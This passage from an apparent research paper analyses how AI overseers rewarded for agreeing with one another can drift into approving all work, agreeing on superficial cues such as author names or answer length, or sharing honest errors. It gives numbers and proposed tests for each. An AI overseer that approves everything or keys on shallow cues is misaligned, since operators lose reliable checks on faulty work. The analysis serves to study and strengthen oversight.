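*Constant approval* is likely when faults are rare and overseers learn from a score for plain agreement. Suppose 90% of the work is sound, and each careful overseer judges 95% of it correctly, with independent errors. Two careful overseers agree on 90.5% of items. An overseer that approves everything agrees with a careful one on 86% and with another like itself on 100%. Careful checking then scores higher only if more than about 76% of the other overseers are careful, which is close to the 79% threshold in the candy game. Even if all of them are, checking scores only 0.045 more per item, so a small penalty for effort would cancel the advantage.

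When faults are less common than an overseer's own mistakes, an overseer that sees a fault should still expect its partner to approve the work, so honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium. With overseers that are right 95% of the time, this happens once fewer than 5% of items are faulty. Serious faults are often rarer than that, so overseers can end up approving everything even if none of them starts out lazy or dishonest.

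The single-model collapses support this prediction, but separate overseers share fewer parameters, so they could take much longer to converge. The prediction would be less credible if separate overseers still rejected planted faulty work as often as they did at the start, after training on plain agreement for well beyond the few hundred steps at which maths models collapsed. Good results early in training would not count against it, because the maths models had those too.

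It is reasonable to expect truthful reports when the rule gives no reward for constant answers, most overseers start out honest, and they can't see one another's verdicts or any cue that predicts those verdicts better than the work does. In the example above, Correlated Agreement gives two careful overseers a reward of 0.146 per item and gives nothing for approving everything. But the incentive shrinks quickly as faults become rarer, and is only 0.016 if 1% of the work is faulty. Spot checks would strengthen it, and overseers that already check carefully may need little incentive.

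This prediction is the least tested, since the theorems cover much simpler learners. One way to test it is to keep a copy of each overseer from before training and give both versions the same work. The prediction would be wrong if, under a rule and conditions like these, the trained overseers' verdicts moved steadily away from the copies' verdicts without becoming more accurate.

*Agreement on superficial features* becomes likely when every overseer can see the same easy cue, such as an earlier score, the author's name or the length of the answer. Subtracting the background rate of agreement doesn't help, because the cue varies from item to item. In the pumpkin example, honesty spread only if more than 80% of the kids started out honest. Kapetanovic and colleagues' judges relied on such a cue before anyone rewarded them for it, so overseers may well start below a similar threshold. To test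 this prediction, an experimenter could change the cue without changing the work. The prediction would be wrong if the change affected the verdicts no more after long training on agreement than before.

*Honest shared error* can occur without strategy or training on agreement. It is likely whenever overseers with similar training read the same evidence, and choosing a model from another company will probably reduce it only slightly. Of the four predictions, this one has by far the most direct evidence. It would be in doubt if pairs of overseers, judging work whose quality later became known, wrongly approved the same items no more often than their individual error rates would predict if their errors were independent.

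An operator may be unable to tell whether AI overseers agree because they honestly made the same mistake or because they relied on the same superficial feature. In both cases, the overseers can get high scores and give confident, matching verdicts. Changing the superficial feature exposes agreement based on it, but does not expose an honest shared mistake. The operator will find that mistake only if someone checks the work against evidence that the overseers did not have in common.
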